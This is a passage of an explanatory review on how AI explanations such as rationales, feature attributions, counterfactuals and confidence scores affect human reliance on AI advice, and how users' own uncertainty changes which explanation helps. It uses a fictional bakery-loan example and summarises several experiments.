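# Which AI explanation a user needs, and how the user's own uncertainty changes it

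## What do explanation, uncertainty and over-reliance mean here?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Banks use it for loans, employers for hiring and hospitals for diagnosis. Researchers call the person the human in the loop, and the usual argument for keeping one is that people will catch the system's mistakes. That requires telling good advice from bad, which is hard to do from a recommendation alone. Designers therefore often add an explanation, meaning further information about the advice, such as the reasons for it or the chance that it is right. The field that builds and tests these explanations is called explainable AI.

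*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) argues that explanation is "an interaction" rather than a property of a statement, because whether a statement explains anything depends on what the user already knows and is trying to do. Different questions therefore call for different explanations, and one worked example helps to distinguish them.

### One loan, six explanations

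In a fictional case, a baker asks a bank for €20,000 to replace an oven. The application shows an income of €38,000, two late card payments in the past year and eleven months of trading. The bank's AI system predicts that the baker will default (fail to repay). A loan officer must accept or reject this prediction, and accepting it means refusing the loan. The screen could show any of six kinds of information beside the prediction.

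| Explanation type | What it gives | What the loan officer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the advice, usually in words | "The business is young and the applicant has recently paid late, so a new monthly instalment is likely to strain its cash." |
| Feature attribution | How much each part of the input pushed the AI towards its answer | A bar chart: late payments push strongly towards default, short trading history somewhat, income slightly the other way |
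| Counterfactual explanation | A change to the input that would have changed the answer | "For a loan of €12,000 the prediction would have been repayment." |
| Example-based explanation | Similar past cases | The files of five earlier borrowers with young food businesses, four of whom defaulted |
| Confidence score | The AI's stated probability that its answer is right | "Default: 78% likely" |
| Alternative advice | Other answers the AI considered | "Also considered: repays in full, with several late instalments" |

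Some of these are explanations only in a loose sense. A confidence score gives no reasons, but it is in the table because the officer can use it, like the others, to decide what to do with the prediction. Alternative advice adds little in a strict yes-or-no task, where the only other answer is the opposite one. It is more useful when there are many possible answers, as in a medical diagnosis.

The counterfactual is easy to misread. It shows the officer that the system's output flips at €12,000, but not whether this baker would repay that amount. The system could be wrong about that, just as it may be wrong about the larger sum. The bar chart likewise describes the system's calculation and only indirectly the baker. A correct prediction can also come with an incorrect explanation, and the reverse, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments.

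### Whose uncertainty, and of what kind?

Model uncertainty is how unsure the AI is about its answer. It need not match the officer's own uncertainty about the baker. The officer may know nothing about bakeries while the screen shows 95% confidence, or feel certain the baker will repay while it shows 55%. Neither figure shows whether the prediction is right, since an AI can be confident and wrong. Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues therefore treated the user's uncertainty, the AI's uncertainty and the AI's correctness as separate factors in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*.

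Each party's uncertainty has two sources. *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with an aunt who sells houses in the countryside and whose nephew or niece asks her to price a luxury home in the city. She gives a wide range, partly because she has little experience with such homes. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that more information could reduce. The range is also wide because similar houses sell for different prices anyway. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the outcome.

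The loan officer is in the same position as the aunt. An officer who has never assessed a bakery can learn more by reading the accounts or asking a colleague, but no amount of reading will reveal whether the baker will fall ill next winter. The AI can have the same two kinds of uncertainty. It has epistemic uncertainty if its training data included few bakeries, and it also has aleatoric uncertainty if bakeries with identical files only sometimes repay.

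The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on which variables the system records. Holstein and colleagues explain that more past examples reduce an AI's epistemic uncertainty but not its aleatoric uncertainty, as long as the recorded variables stay the same. Adding a relevant variable, such as the years left on the bakery's lease, can make some of what looked like chance predictable. It also tends to increase epistemic uncertainty, because the system has more to learn from the same number of examples.

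The officer's own epistemic uncertainty matters most to the choice of explanation, because it is the part of the uncertainty that an explanation might reduce. An explanation can at best show that the baker's future health is still undetermined. An officer who mistakes chance for personal ignorance may keep looking for reasons that do not exist.

People do not always know how much they know. Experiments commonly ask participants how confident they are, which measures a feeling. Other measures, such as how often someone errs without help, show their actual lack of knowledge. Holstein and colleagues note that people can be overconfident or underconfident depending on how expert they think they are. A lender with twenty years in mortgages may feel sure about the bakery and be mistaken, while a trainee who grew up over a bakery may know more than they suppose. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) studied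 how to bring self-confidence into line with competence. Many experiments do little to separate the two because, according to Raees and Papangelis, researchers mostly record users' expertise through self-reports.

### Reliance, trust and effort

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, define reliance as behaviour, namely whether a person follows or overrides the AI's recommendation. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, as when the officer accepts a recommendation to refuse a baker who would have repaid. Under-reliance is overriding correct advice, as when the officer lends despite a recommendation to refuse and the baker defaults. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice, case by case. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gave this as a common definition but noted that the literature had not defined the term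 well. Raees and Papangelis (2026) still found researchers using fragmented measures.

The definitions depend on correctness rather than on how often people follow the AI because, as *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) explains, researchers have not agreed on a proper acceptance rate. An officer who accepts 80% of predictions may be doing very well or very badly.

Researchers disagree about whether over-reliance depends on what the person would have decided alone. Suppose the officer wrongly refuses the baker. The AI's advice may have changed a correct first impression, or the officer may have been about to refuse anyway. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argued that this difference matters both ethically and scientifically, and proposed asking for a decision before showing the advice. They count only the cases in which that first decision and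 the advice disagree. If the person was wrong and the AI was right, switching is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first decision is under-reliance. If the person was right and the AI was wrong, keeping the first decision is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same four outcomes and also warns that reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the AI agree from the start.

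Schoeffer and colleagues point out that asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation doesn't match many real settings, and that people who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten scored only the final decision against the advice, ten used the stricter scheme of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a measure of how far the technology dominates its user. An officer who would have refused the baker anyway counts as over-reliant only under the simpler scoring, so two experiments can report different rates of over-reliance for identical behaviour.

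Some wrong advice is also impossible to detect. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person could learn, from random ones, which do not. If the AI regularly misjudges seasonal businesses, a careful officer could notice. But if 78 in 100 applicants with this baker's file default, a prediction of default will be wrong for the other 22 by chance alone. If all errors were random, the best policy would be to always follow the AI if it is better than the person on average and never follow it if it is worse, and no explanation could improve on that.

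Trust is an attitude towards the adviser, and it can differ from behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues note that a customer may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, also notes that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system. Trust and behaviour are still loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated trust and willingness to rely on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between people. When users rate an explanation as trustworthy, we therefore learn their opinion of it, but little about what they will do when the AI's next prediction is wrong.

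Cognitive load is the mental effort that a task demands. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, response time or eye tracking. Five old case files take longer to read than one line of advice, and people weigh the effort against the benefit. Raees and Papangelis contrast an email to one's boss, which is worth some effort to get right, with judging the mood of a tweet, which hardly is. An officer with forty applications to clear by evening may accept the prediction to save work. Load would then be a cause of over-reliance, and more material on the screen could make it worse. Only five of the 22 experiments in the review reported a measure of mental demand.

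### Why a single accuracy figure misleads

The remaining measure, the accuracy of the final decision, was the most common, reported in 16 of the 22 experiments. In a yes-or-no task it mixes two behaviours, as simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases. Let *a* be the share of right advice that the user accepts, and *b* the share of wrong advice that the user accepts. The final decision is correct when the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, so

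accuracy = 0.8*a* + 0.2(1 − *b*).

Suppose the AI predicts that 100 applicants will default and is right about 80 of them. (A real bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so a test of this kind needs past cases with known outcomes.) Without an explanation, the officer accepts 70% of the right predictions and 50% of the wrong ones. The table compares two imaginary explanations, one that makes the officer more likely to accept any prediction and one that only helps the officer spot wrong predictions.

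| | *a* | *b* | Accuracy | Loans to people who default | Sound applicants refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66% | 24 | 10 |
| Persuasive explanation | 80% | 60% | 72% | 16 | 12 |
| Error-revealing explanation | 70% | 20% | 72% | 24 | 4 |

The persuasive explanation raises both *a* and *b* by 10 points. Accuracy gains 8 points from the right advice and loses 2 on the wrong advice, a net gain of 6 that brings it to 72%, but over-reliance also goes up. The error-revealing explanation reaches 72% by cutting over-reliance from 50% to 20%, a difference the accuracy column doesn't show.

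Schoeffer and colleagues show that when users cannot tell right advice from wrong, persuading them to accept more of it changes their accuracy by (2*p* − 1) points for every point of extra acceptance, where *p* is the AI's accuracy. Ten points of extra acceptance raise users' accuracy by 4 points if the AI is 70% accurate, 6 if it is 80% accurate, and 9 if it is 95% accurate. So the more accurate the AI, the more an explanation raises users' accuracy merely by persuading them, and the weaker a rise in accuracy is as evidence that they caught any mistakes.

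A user who accepts every prediction scores the same as the AI alone, here 80%. To score higher, the user must reject a larger number of wrong predictions than right ones, which is hard when right ones are four times as common. Even with the error-revealing explanation in the table, the officer scores below 80%, because he or she rejects 16 wrong predictions and 24 right ones. A person and an AI achieve human-AI synergy when they score higher together than either does alone.

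How often a user accepts an AI's advice does not determine how accurate the final decisions are. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten and a user who follows it in seven out of ten. Depending on which seven the user follows, the final decisions can be from 40% to 100% correct.

The results of a recent experiment closely match the persuasive row of the table. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases by design. The plainest display gave only the AI's overall verdict. The richest added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, with a written rationale for each verdict. Accuracy was 61.8% with the plainest display and 66.9% with the richest. Acceptance of right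 advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, but rejection of wrong advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. That is a loss of nearly nine tenths of a point on wrong advice for each point gained on right advice, compared with a full point if agreement had increased uniformly. With every display, people were less accurate than the AI would have been alone.

The evidence for that result is firmer on accepting right advice than on rejecting wrong advice. Acceptance of right advice clearly differed across the experiment's four displays (p = .0008), while the differences in rejecting wrong advice could have been chance (p = .218). When Mishra and colleagues pooled the conditions, showing the separate verdicts did lower the rejection of wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = .040). The evidence on wrong advice is weaker partly because only a quarter of the trials included it. Experiments with a fairly accurate AI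 measure over-reliance least precisely, because it can be observed only in the minority of cases where the AI errs.

Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. For every eight bad loans the persuasive explanation helps the bank avoid, it leads the officer to turn away two more sound applicants. The bank may be pleased with that, but those applicants are worse off. If a wrongful refusal counts for more than four times as much as a bad loan, the officer did better with no explanation.

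## Which explanation answers which question?

If the loan officer and the baker both asked the bank to explain its prediction, the officer might want to know whether it is right, and the baker how to get the loan. A bar chart of the factors behind the prediction gives the officer something to check, but it doesn't tell the baker what to change. To help designers match an explanation to each question, several groups of researchers have listed the questions people bring to AI systems.

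### Three lists of questions

Hoffman and colleagues drew on earlier literature to list ten questions that lead people to seek an explanation. They call these questions "triggers" and pair each with a goal.

| Trigger | The user's goal |
|---|---|
| How do I use it? | Get the main task done |
| How does it work? | Feel satisfied at understanding the system in general |
| What did it just do? | Feel satisfied at understanding one decision |
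| What does it achieve? | Understand the system's functions and uses |
| What will it do next? | Feel trust, because the system is observable and predictable |
| How much effort will this take? | Feel effective and get the main task done |
| What do I do if it gets it wrong? | Avoid mistakes |
| How do I avoid the failure modes? | Reduce errors |
| What would it have done if x were different? | Satisfy curiosity about the system |
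| Why didn't it do z? | Satisfy curiosity about one decision |

Four of these goals are feelings, and a user can feel satisfied without understanding anything. Only two of the ten questions are about the AI's mistakes.

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, reviewed existing methods of explaining AI, listed the questions each method could answer, and had four other experts check the list. Their "question bank" has nine categories. Six concern the system's reasoning: how it works overall, why it gave this result, why it didn't give another, what it would do with a different input, what would produce a different result, and what could change without altering the result. The other three concern its training data, output and performance.

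They then interviewed 20 designers of AI products at IBM about what users want to know. The interviews yielded 170 user questions, and the nine categories covered 124 of them. Liao and colleagues set aside 22 of the rest as too specific to generalise. The other 24 included questions about how the system changes over time, how other people have fared with it and what a term means.

The designers often ranked "why" questions at the top, and said that users asked them mainly after an unexpected result. One designer of a supply-chain tool said that the reason for a predicted delay determines what the user does next. The user can't do anything about bad weather, but may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. All 20 designers worked for one company, though, and they reported their users' questions second-hand.

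Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, object that the question bank came without evidence that the recommended methods answer users' questions. From the technical literature, they picked 12 forms of explanation that require no knowledge of AI, drew each one on a card, and gave the cards to 32 people in the Vancouver area who had no AI training. The participants imagined using an AI to price a house, predict their risk of diabetes, judge a self-driving car or prepare for an exam on birds, then chose and ranked the cards that would help them.

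Each choice served one of 11 goals that Jin and colleagues had collected from earlier research:

- calibrating trust, ensuring safety and detecting bias
- dealing with an unexpected prediction, or with an expected one
- telling similar cases apart and learning from the AI
- improving the predicted outcome
- communicating with other people and writing reports
- trading off several objectives

In the interviews, people with these goals wanted either to verify the AI's prediction or to improve something for themselves, such as their knowledge or the outcome. The officer mostly has the first motive and the baker the second. The cards held made-up content, and nobody made a decision that could turn out right or wrong, so *EUCA* records which explanations people expect to help them but doesn't test whether they do.

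### Six questions about the baker's loan

If the officer first asks why the system predicted default, a feature attribution or a rationale answers the question. One common attribution method compares the baker with an average applicant and shows how far each detail moved the prediction away from the average. Participants in *EUCA* found attribution charts easy to read and selected them on 143 of 248 occasions.

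The chart does not show how the prediction would change if a detail changed. Suppose the system predicts a 78% risk of default for the baker, who has been trading for eleven months, and would predict 66% at the average of five years, all else equal. The chart's bar for trading time would then point towards default, and the officer might conclude that waiting a little would help. But the predicted risk could also rise to 82% at eighteen months, perhaps because many past borrowers ran out of start-up money around then. The bar would look the same either way, because it only compares eleven months with five years. Some *EUCA* participants drew similar conclusions about what to change. One saw that body weight counted for more than exercise in a diabetes prediction and decided to change their diet rather than go to the gym.

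If the officer expected repayment, their question is why the system didn't predict it. A contrasting case answers this, such as a second bakery with the same income and no late payments that the system predicts will repay. Alternative advice gives the other answer but not why the system rejected it. Designers told Liao and colleagues that their tools could answer "why" but not "why not". One tool could explain that a pair of jeans wouldn't sell because of its boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have done better. The contrast with the second bakery shows one difference that affects the prediction, but not whether that difference matters most. When there are many possible answers, as in a diagnosis, the user may also have to tell the system which one they expected.

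The baker is more likely to ask what would change the result. A counterfactual explanation shows this directly. In *EUCA*, a participant pricing a house said the counterfactual card was the only one that showed how to raise the price. But the smallest change that flips a prediction may be useless, since €12,000 may not buy an oven. Participants therefore wanted suggestions limited to things they could control and afford. Some also confused counterfactuals with feature attributions, because both highlight a few details of the case.

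To find out what happened to similar applicants, the officer needs example-based explanations that include whether the borrowers repaid as well as what the system predicted. Four defaults among five earlier borrowers is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if only half of all such borrowers defaulted, a random five would include at least four defaulters about 19% of the time. The files also don't show why the system counts these five as similar. *EUCA* participants liked reasoning from similar cases, but they had to compare the details themselves and got confused when the system made different predictions for those cases.

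A confidence score shows how sure the system is, but not where the uncertainty comes from or what to do about it. Designers repeatedly dismissed such scores for that reason, and some *EUCA* participants struggled to understand them. Others were ready to assume their own estimate was wrong if the AI disagreed with high certainty.

The six displays on the officer's screen all concern this one baker, so none of them explains how the system works in general. A general explanation requires a ranking of what matters across all applicants, or a set of rules that approximates the whole system. A general rule may not cover this baker, and its length is hard to get right. Participants found even a two-level decision tree confusing, while one complained that a short rule for identifying a bird could apply to many other species.

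### Does a matching explanation improve decisions?

Iris Vessey proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to make sense of conflicting experiments on graphs and tables. A graph suits someone looking for a trend, and a table suits someone who needs an exact figure. According to the theory, people solve a problem by forming a mental picture of it from the task and the information they have. This is easier when the information fits the task. Otherwise, they must first convert the information into a form they can use, which takes effort and makes errors more likely.

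Haag (2026) applies this to AI in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. The explanation type is part of the information, so performance should depend on how well the type suits the task. In the baker's case, the mismatch can be worse than the theory describes, because the bar chart doesn't contain the €12,000 figure and the baker can't work it out from the chart, even with extra mental effort.

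The theory does not predict that any one type is best overall. Suppose people given feature attributions correctly answer 80% of "why" questions and 60% of "what would change it" questions, while people given counterfactuals correctly answer 60% and 80%. Both types average 70%. Haag pools many experiments and finds no significant effect of explanation type, but this does not refute the theory, because the benefits of a good fit may cancel out across tasks.

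To test the theory, researchers would have to decide in advance which type of explanation fits which task, then try every type on every task. The theory would lose support if the matched types did no better than the others in a large enough experiment, or if one type did best on every task. Researchers need to decide in advance because if they judged the fit by how well people performed, no result could contradict the theory.

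Applying it to advice is also difficult because the officer has to accept or reject a prediction, and an explanation such as the €12,000 counterfactual can answer its question perfectly without helping with that decision. Even a good answer to "why" helps only an officer who knows enough about bakeries to see that the reasons are bad.

### What people prefer

Researchers have more often asked people which explanation they like. In *From Facts to Foils*, Trapp and Sadeghi (2025) asked this about smart environments, such as homes where fixed rules control the devices. If a rule turns the heating off whenever a window is open, a causal explanation would be "The heating is off because the window is open." A counterfactual explanation would be "If you had closed the window, the heating would be on."

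In a study of 17 people, participants preferred causal explanations when time was short and liked their simpler wording, but they preferred counterfactuals when they wanted to fix a problem. This fits an earlier idea. *Counterfactual Explanations in Smart Environments* recounts that Lim and colleagues speculated in 2009 that "how to" and "what if" answers might suit such environments better than "why" answers. The sample is small, and the setting favours counterfactuals because closing the window really does turn the heating on, whereas asking for a smaller loan is only sure to change the bank's prediction.

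*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) analysed a larger survey from 2022, in which 698 people in the United States each read one of six scenarios, including a refused loan, a medical diagnosis and a late arrival predicted by a driving app. They then ranked six explanations of the result. One listed every relevant factor, one was a counterfactual, and the other four compared the person with other people or with their own past.

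Overall, people rated the complete list highest on every measure, including trust and usefulness, even though they found it harder to pick out the important information. In the loan scenario, however, people preferred the counterfactual and a comparison with someone who had got the loan. For the late arrival, a comparison with the person's usual journey did about as well as the complete list.

These participants imagined being the person affected by the decision, so their preference for counterfactuals is evidence about what to tell the baker, but little evidence about what to show the officer. Some preferences also depended on what people already believed. In written comments, 135 participants mentioned particular factors they thought should or shouldn't count. One person in the loan scenario wrote of being unemployed, "There is no other reason that matters." An explanation that agreed with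 a mistaken belief of this kind would be popular but wouldn't correct the belief.

Users can also like an explanation without making better decisions with it. Hoffman and colleagues separate two ways of evaluating an explanation, neither of which measures users' decisions. Independent judges assess the explanation's goodness with a checklist, while users' satisfaction is how well they feel they understand the system.

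*ACTER* (2024) describes a test of performance in which participants saw crashes by an AI driver on a simulated motorway, along with explanations, and tried to identify and correct what had gone wrong. Trapp and Sadeghi's participants preferred counterfactuals for this sort of problem-solving, but in the motorway test counterfactuals did not help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures. The two groups in the comparison corrected 17.0% and 18.5% of them. The two results don't conflict, because a simulated motorway is a harder setting than a smart home, but people's preference for counterfactuals in one setting doesn't guarantee better performance in another.

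### When people read too much into an explanation

Matching also assumes that people notice when an explanation doesn't answer their question, but Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found in *Explanation Navigator* that they often don't. In their scenario, an AI gives each application for a higher credit-card limit a score from 0 to 100, and the lender approves applications that score 50 or more.

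They first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning, who saw three explanations of one applicant's score of 31. The first was a feature attribution and the second a counterfactual. The third was a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one detail varied and the rest stayed fixed. For each explanation, the interviewees answered four questions:

1. Which three details had the biggest impact on the score?
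2. Did a particular detail raise or lower it?
3. Would the score go up or down if that detail increased?
4. What could the applicant change to reach 50?

No single explanation answers all four questions, but the interviewees rarely concluded that an answer was missing. Instead, they made assumptions about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine thought the feature attribution showed which way the score would move if a detail increased. Seven thought the counterfactual listed the most important details. All nine judged importance from the shape of the curves. But a steep curve shows how much the score would move if the detail changed. For example, an applicant whose on-time payments are exactly average may have a steep curve for that detail even though it contributed nothing to their score.

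Showing all three explanations together didn't reliably correct these mistakes. People tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and treat the others as confirmation. A chatbot that chose a suitable explanation for each question, as other automatic systems do, didn't reliably help either. One interviewee read the feature attribution and still believed that the counterfactual showed which details were important.

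Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot, the Explanation Navigator, that tells users why the explanation they have can't answer their question, then gives them one that can. They tested it online with 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or curves. One group got the explanation with a short note on what it showed. A second group used a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third used the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without a chatbot. For six of the ten, the correct answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

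| | Feature attribution | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation with a short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Full Navigator | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Random guessing would have scored about 28% on these questions about the feature attribution, which had three or four options each, so people without a chatbot did no better than chance at recognising what the chart couldn't tell them. With the Navigator, scores on the questions the chart could answer rose from 67.6% to 80.4%. Its users had therefore not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered those scores.

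Part of the improvement may have come from extra attention. Both chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without one, and were instructed to look for the explanation's limits. The comparison between the two chatbots is more convincing because their users spent nearly the same amount of time. It suggests that people learn an explanation's limits better when they also see where to find the missing answer. The experiment did not test whether this knowledge helps people reject wrong advice, because nobody had to approve or refuse an application.

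Participants' ratings again did not match their understanding. The Navigator more than doubled people's ability to recognise a question that the explanation couldn't answer, but its users did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. People who had learned only the limits of the feature attribution understood it better than those without a chatbot, but rated it as less detailed.

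## How does a user's uncertainty change which explanation helps?

Two loan officers can both ask why the system predicts that the baker will default and still need different answers. One has assessed food businesses for twenty years and expects the baker to repay, so she can check the answer against what she knows. The other started last month, has no particular expectation, and has little to check the answer against.

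*Who Needs Explanation and When?* (Jiang, Kahai and Yang, 2022) reports a field experiment with medical advice from an AI. It compared the effects of alternative advice, confidence scores and rationales on both acceptance (judging the AI's advice sound) and adoption (acting on it). As users' epistemic uncertainty rose, only rationales helped, while alternative advice and confidence scores could hinder acceptance.

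When an explanation's effect depends on the user's uncertainty, statisticians call this an interaction. Suppose we rate users' uncertainty from 0 to 4, and a confidence score raises acceptance by 6 percentage points among users at level 0. If that gain shrinks by 2 points with each level, it reaches zero at level 3, and at level 4 the score lowers acceptance by 2 points. With equal numbers of users at every level, the score still raises acceptance by 2 points on average. A designer who saw only the average would show the score to everyone, including the users whose acceptance it lowers.

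To learn how a user's uncertainty changes which explanation helps, researchers have to measure that uncertainty, test more than one type of explanation, and check whether the effect of each type changes with the uncertainty. They rarely do all three. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers and found that most dealt with a single source of uncertainty: the data, the model, the explanation method or the person. It also noted that nobody had yet produced a structured overview of the person's uncertainty.

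### Why an unsure user might need reasons

The medical experiment measured acceptance and adoption, so any reason given for the pattern is an interpretation. The most natural interpretation is that a rationale gives users knowledge they lack, while alternatives and probabilities add possibilities they cannot weigh.

The new loan officer could follow a rationale about late payments and strained cash even without knowing anything about bakeries, and may learn from it to look at cash flow. Given alternative advice, an experienced officer could check the accounts and decide which outcome is more likely, but the new officer would have two possible outcomes and no better way to choose between them. A confidence score of 78% would likewise leave the new officer with a doubt they can't resolve.

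For confidence scores, though, probability theory suggests the opposite, that they should be easiest to use for the people who know least. Someone with no opinion about the baker can adopt the 78% as their own estimate, while someone with an opinion has to work out how to combine the two. If a score instead makes the people who know least less willing to accept the prediction, perhaps that is because they had assumed it was certain until they saw the score. Their acceptance would then fall because they had correctly understood that the prediction might be wrong.

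*Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* gives some support to the claim that explanations fill a gap in knowledge. In its experiments, a system recommended files to delete. Participants who saw explanations reported less uncertainty about the information, had about three times the odds of deleting the files, and checked the file system less often and for less time. The results were the same whether or not participants had learned the file names beforehand. If explanations worked by filling a gap, we might expect those who had not learned the names to benefit more, although knowing a file's name may tell someone little about whether the file is still needed.

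The theoretical paper *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* offers a rival account, in which a fluent rationale may itself lead people to wrong answers. A person who reads good reasons for one answer may look for evidence that fits it and never think of another. They can reason carefully and still go wrong because they are comparing too few possibilities. An explanation that lists plausible alternatives and the evidence that would decide between them could help them consider more answers. The paper also allows that a percentage alone may improve people's sense of how reliable the system is without helping them find a better answer.

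The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different ways of presenting alternatives. "Also considered: repays in full, with several late instalments" gives the new officer only a possibility. "Repayment is likelier if the two late payments came before the bakery opened" also gives the officer a way to check it, which makes it partly a rationale. If unsure users reject alternatives only because they can't weigh them, this second version should solve the problem.

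The two accounts do differ on what happens when the AI is wrong. If a rationale teaches the new officer something about small businesses, it should sometimes help them notice that the reasons don't fit the business at hand. If it only narrows their thinking, they should accept wrong advice about as readily as right advice. Higher acceptance among unsure users is compatible with both accounts, so only results that separate right advice from wrong can show which is correct.

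### When more acceptance means more errors

An explanation that makes unsure users more likely to accept the AI's advice improves their decisions only if the AI tends to be right in the cases where they are unsure. But the AI may be unreliable in those same cases. For example, if a bakery puzzles the officer because it has an unusual business model, the AI's training data may have included few such businesses.

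Suppose the system is right about 80% of ordinary applications but only 55% of unusual ones, and a rationale makes the officer 20 points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong. The officer's accuracy rises by 12 points on the ordinary applications but by only 2 on the unusual ones. If the system were right about fewer than half of the unusual applications, the same rationale would make the officer less accurate on them, even though those are the cases where the officer feels most in need of help.

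An experiment on face matching, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person, suggests how unsure people treat advice. In one condition of *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants saw the AI's advice only if they asked for it. They followed advice they had requested more often than other participants followed advice that appeared automatically, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. The paper suggests that people asked when they were unsure, and that being unsure made them more willing to follow the advice. When the AI was wrong, participants who hadn't asked for its advice made fewer errors than those who saw it, but they made more errors when the AI was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

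Nobody measured uncertainty directly in that comparison, and participants chose when to ask, so the cases where they asked were probably also harder. Still, the result fits the concern that unsure people accept advice more readily without judging it any better.

### Hard digits and unclear reviews

Cau and colleagues ran two online studies that included both user uncertainty and wrong advice. In one, 659 people identified a handwritten digit. In the other, 665 people judged whether a customer review was good, average or bad. Each person saw one item with the AI's prediction, and most also saw one of three styles of explanation, which the researchers named after forms of logical reasoning.

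| Style | Reasoning it invites | With a digit | With a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | From examples to a general rule | Three similar digits | Three similar reviews |
| Abductive | From a result to its likeliest cause | A heat map of the parts that counted most | Highlighting of the words that counted most |
| Deductive | From a rule and a cause to a result | A sentence giving reasons | The ten most important words for each sentiment, with weights |

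The inductive style is an example-based explanation, and the abductive style is a feature attribution. The deductive style was a rationale in the digit study but closer to a feature attribution in the review study, so its results are hard to compare across the two.

To measure user uncertainty, Cau and colleagues first had 30 people identify 70 digits without any AI. They labelled a digit as high in uncertainty if at most 40% of these people got it right, and used a similar procedure for the reviews. The label describes the item rather than the participant, so someone who recognised a badly written 4 at once would still count as uncertain. It also includes aleatoric uncertainty, since a digit written halfway between a 4 and a 9 may stay ambiguous however many digits someone has seen.

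People were more accurate on the low-uncertainty items, which was nearly guaranteed because the items were labeled by how accurately other people had judged them. On reviews, the odds of agreeing with the AI were about 1.8 times as high for easy items as for hard ones, and on digits difficulty made no clear difference. Cau and colleagues had expected people to follow the AI more on hard items. When asked to rank what had helped them, participants put the digit or review itself first, ahead of the explanation, at both levels of difficulty.

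The explanation styles strongly affected agreement with the AI, and these effects varied with how sure the AI was. The table shows how each style changed the odds of agreement compared with no explanation. Multiplying the odds by 3.8 would raise a 50% chance of agreement to 79%.

| Style | Digits, AI sure | Digits, AI unsure | Reviews, AI sure | Reviews, AI unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive | × 3.8 | × 3.7 | no clear change | × 2.8 |
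| Abductive | × 0.3 | × 5.3 | × 0.4 | × 5.1 |
| Deductive | no clear change | no clear change | no clear change | × 2.7 |

Similar cases were the most consistently persuasive explanations, and on digits they led people to over-rely on the AI. When the AI was sure, they cut people's odds of identifying the digit correctly to about a fifth of what they were without an explanation. The drop came from cases where the AI was wrong, when the odds fell to about an eighth. Deductive explanations also cut the odds when the AI was sure, to just under a third, but heat maps did not. On reviews, no style of explanation clearly changed accuracy.

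Cau and colleagues attribute the persuasion to the system choosing all its examples from the class it predicted. If it misreads a 4 as a 9, the participant sees the digit beside three 9s that resemble it, but never a 4 that might resemble it more. The examples only show what a 9 can look like, but the participant takes them as evidence that this digit is a 9. This account is plausible but untested, since no group saw examples from a competing class. Cau and colleagues also describe the effect as consistent across both studies, which slightly overstates the results, because showing similar reviews did not clearly raise agreement when the AI was confident.

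The heat maps and highlighted words made people disagree with a confident AI and agree with an unsure one, the opposite of what a designer would want. Cau and colleagues leave the reason to further research.

Cau and colleagues tested whether the effect of each style changed with the AI's uncertainty, but not whether it changed with the user's, so their results neither confirm nor refute the pattern in the medical experiment.

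Their results do show that a system offering a rationale only to participants who admitted to doubt would have missed most of those who needed one. Participants said whether they were "very confident" or "not very confident" in their decision. On the hard digits, 65.5% were very confident, and 92 of those 215 people were wrong. On the hard reviews, 86% were very confident, and 211 of those 284 people were wrong. On the easy reviews, 87.2% were very confident, so confidence barely differed between reviews that most people misjudge and reviews that most judge correctly.

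Participants gave these confidence ratings after seeing the AI's advice and, in most cases, an explanation. Some of their confidence may have come from the AI, so the ratings are a poor measure of how unsure they were before they saw the advice.

### Asking about confidence first

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 recorded people's confidence or first answers before showing them any advice. The results fairly consistently show that unsure people are more open to advice, but there is less evidence that they need a different type of explanation.

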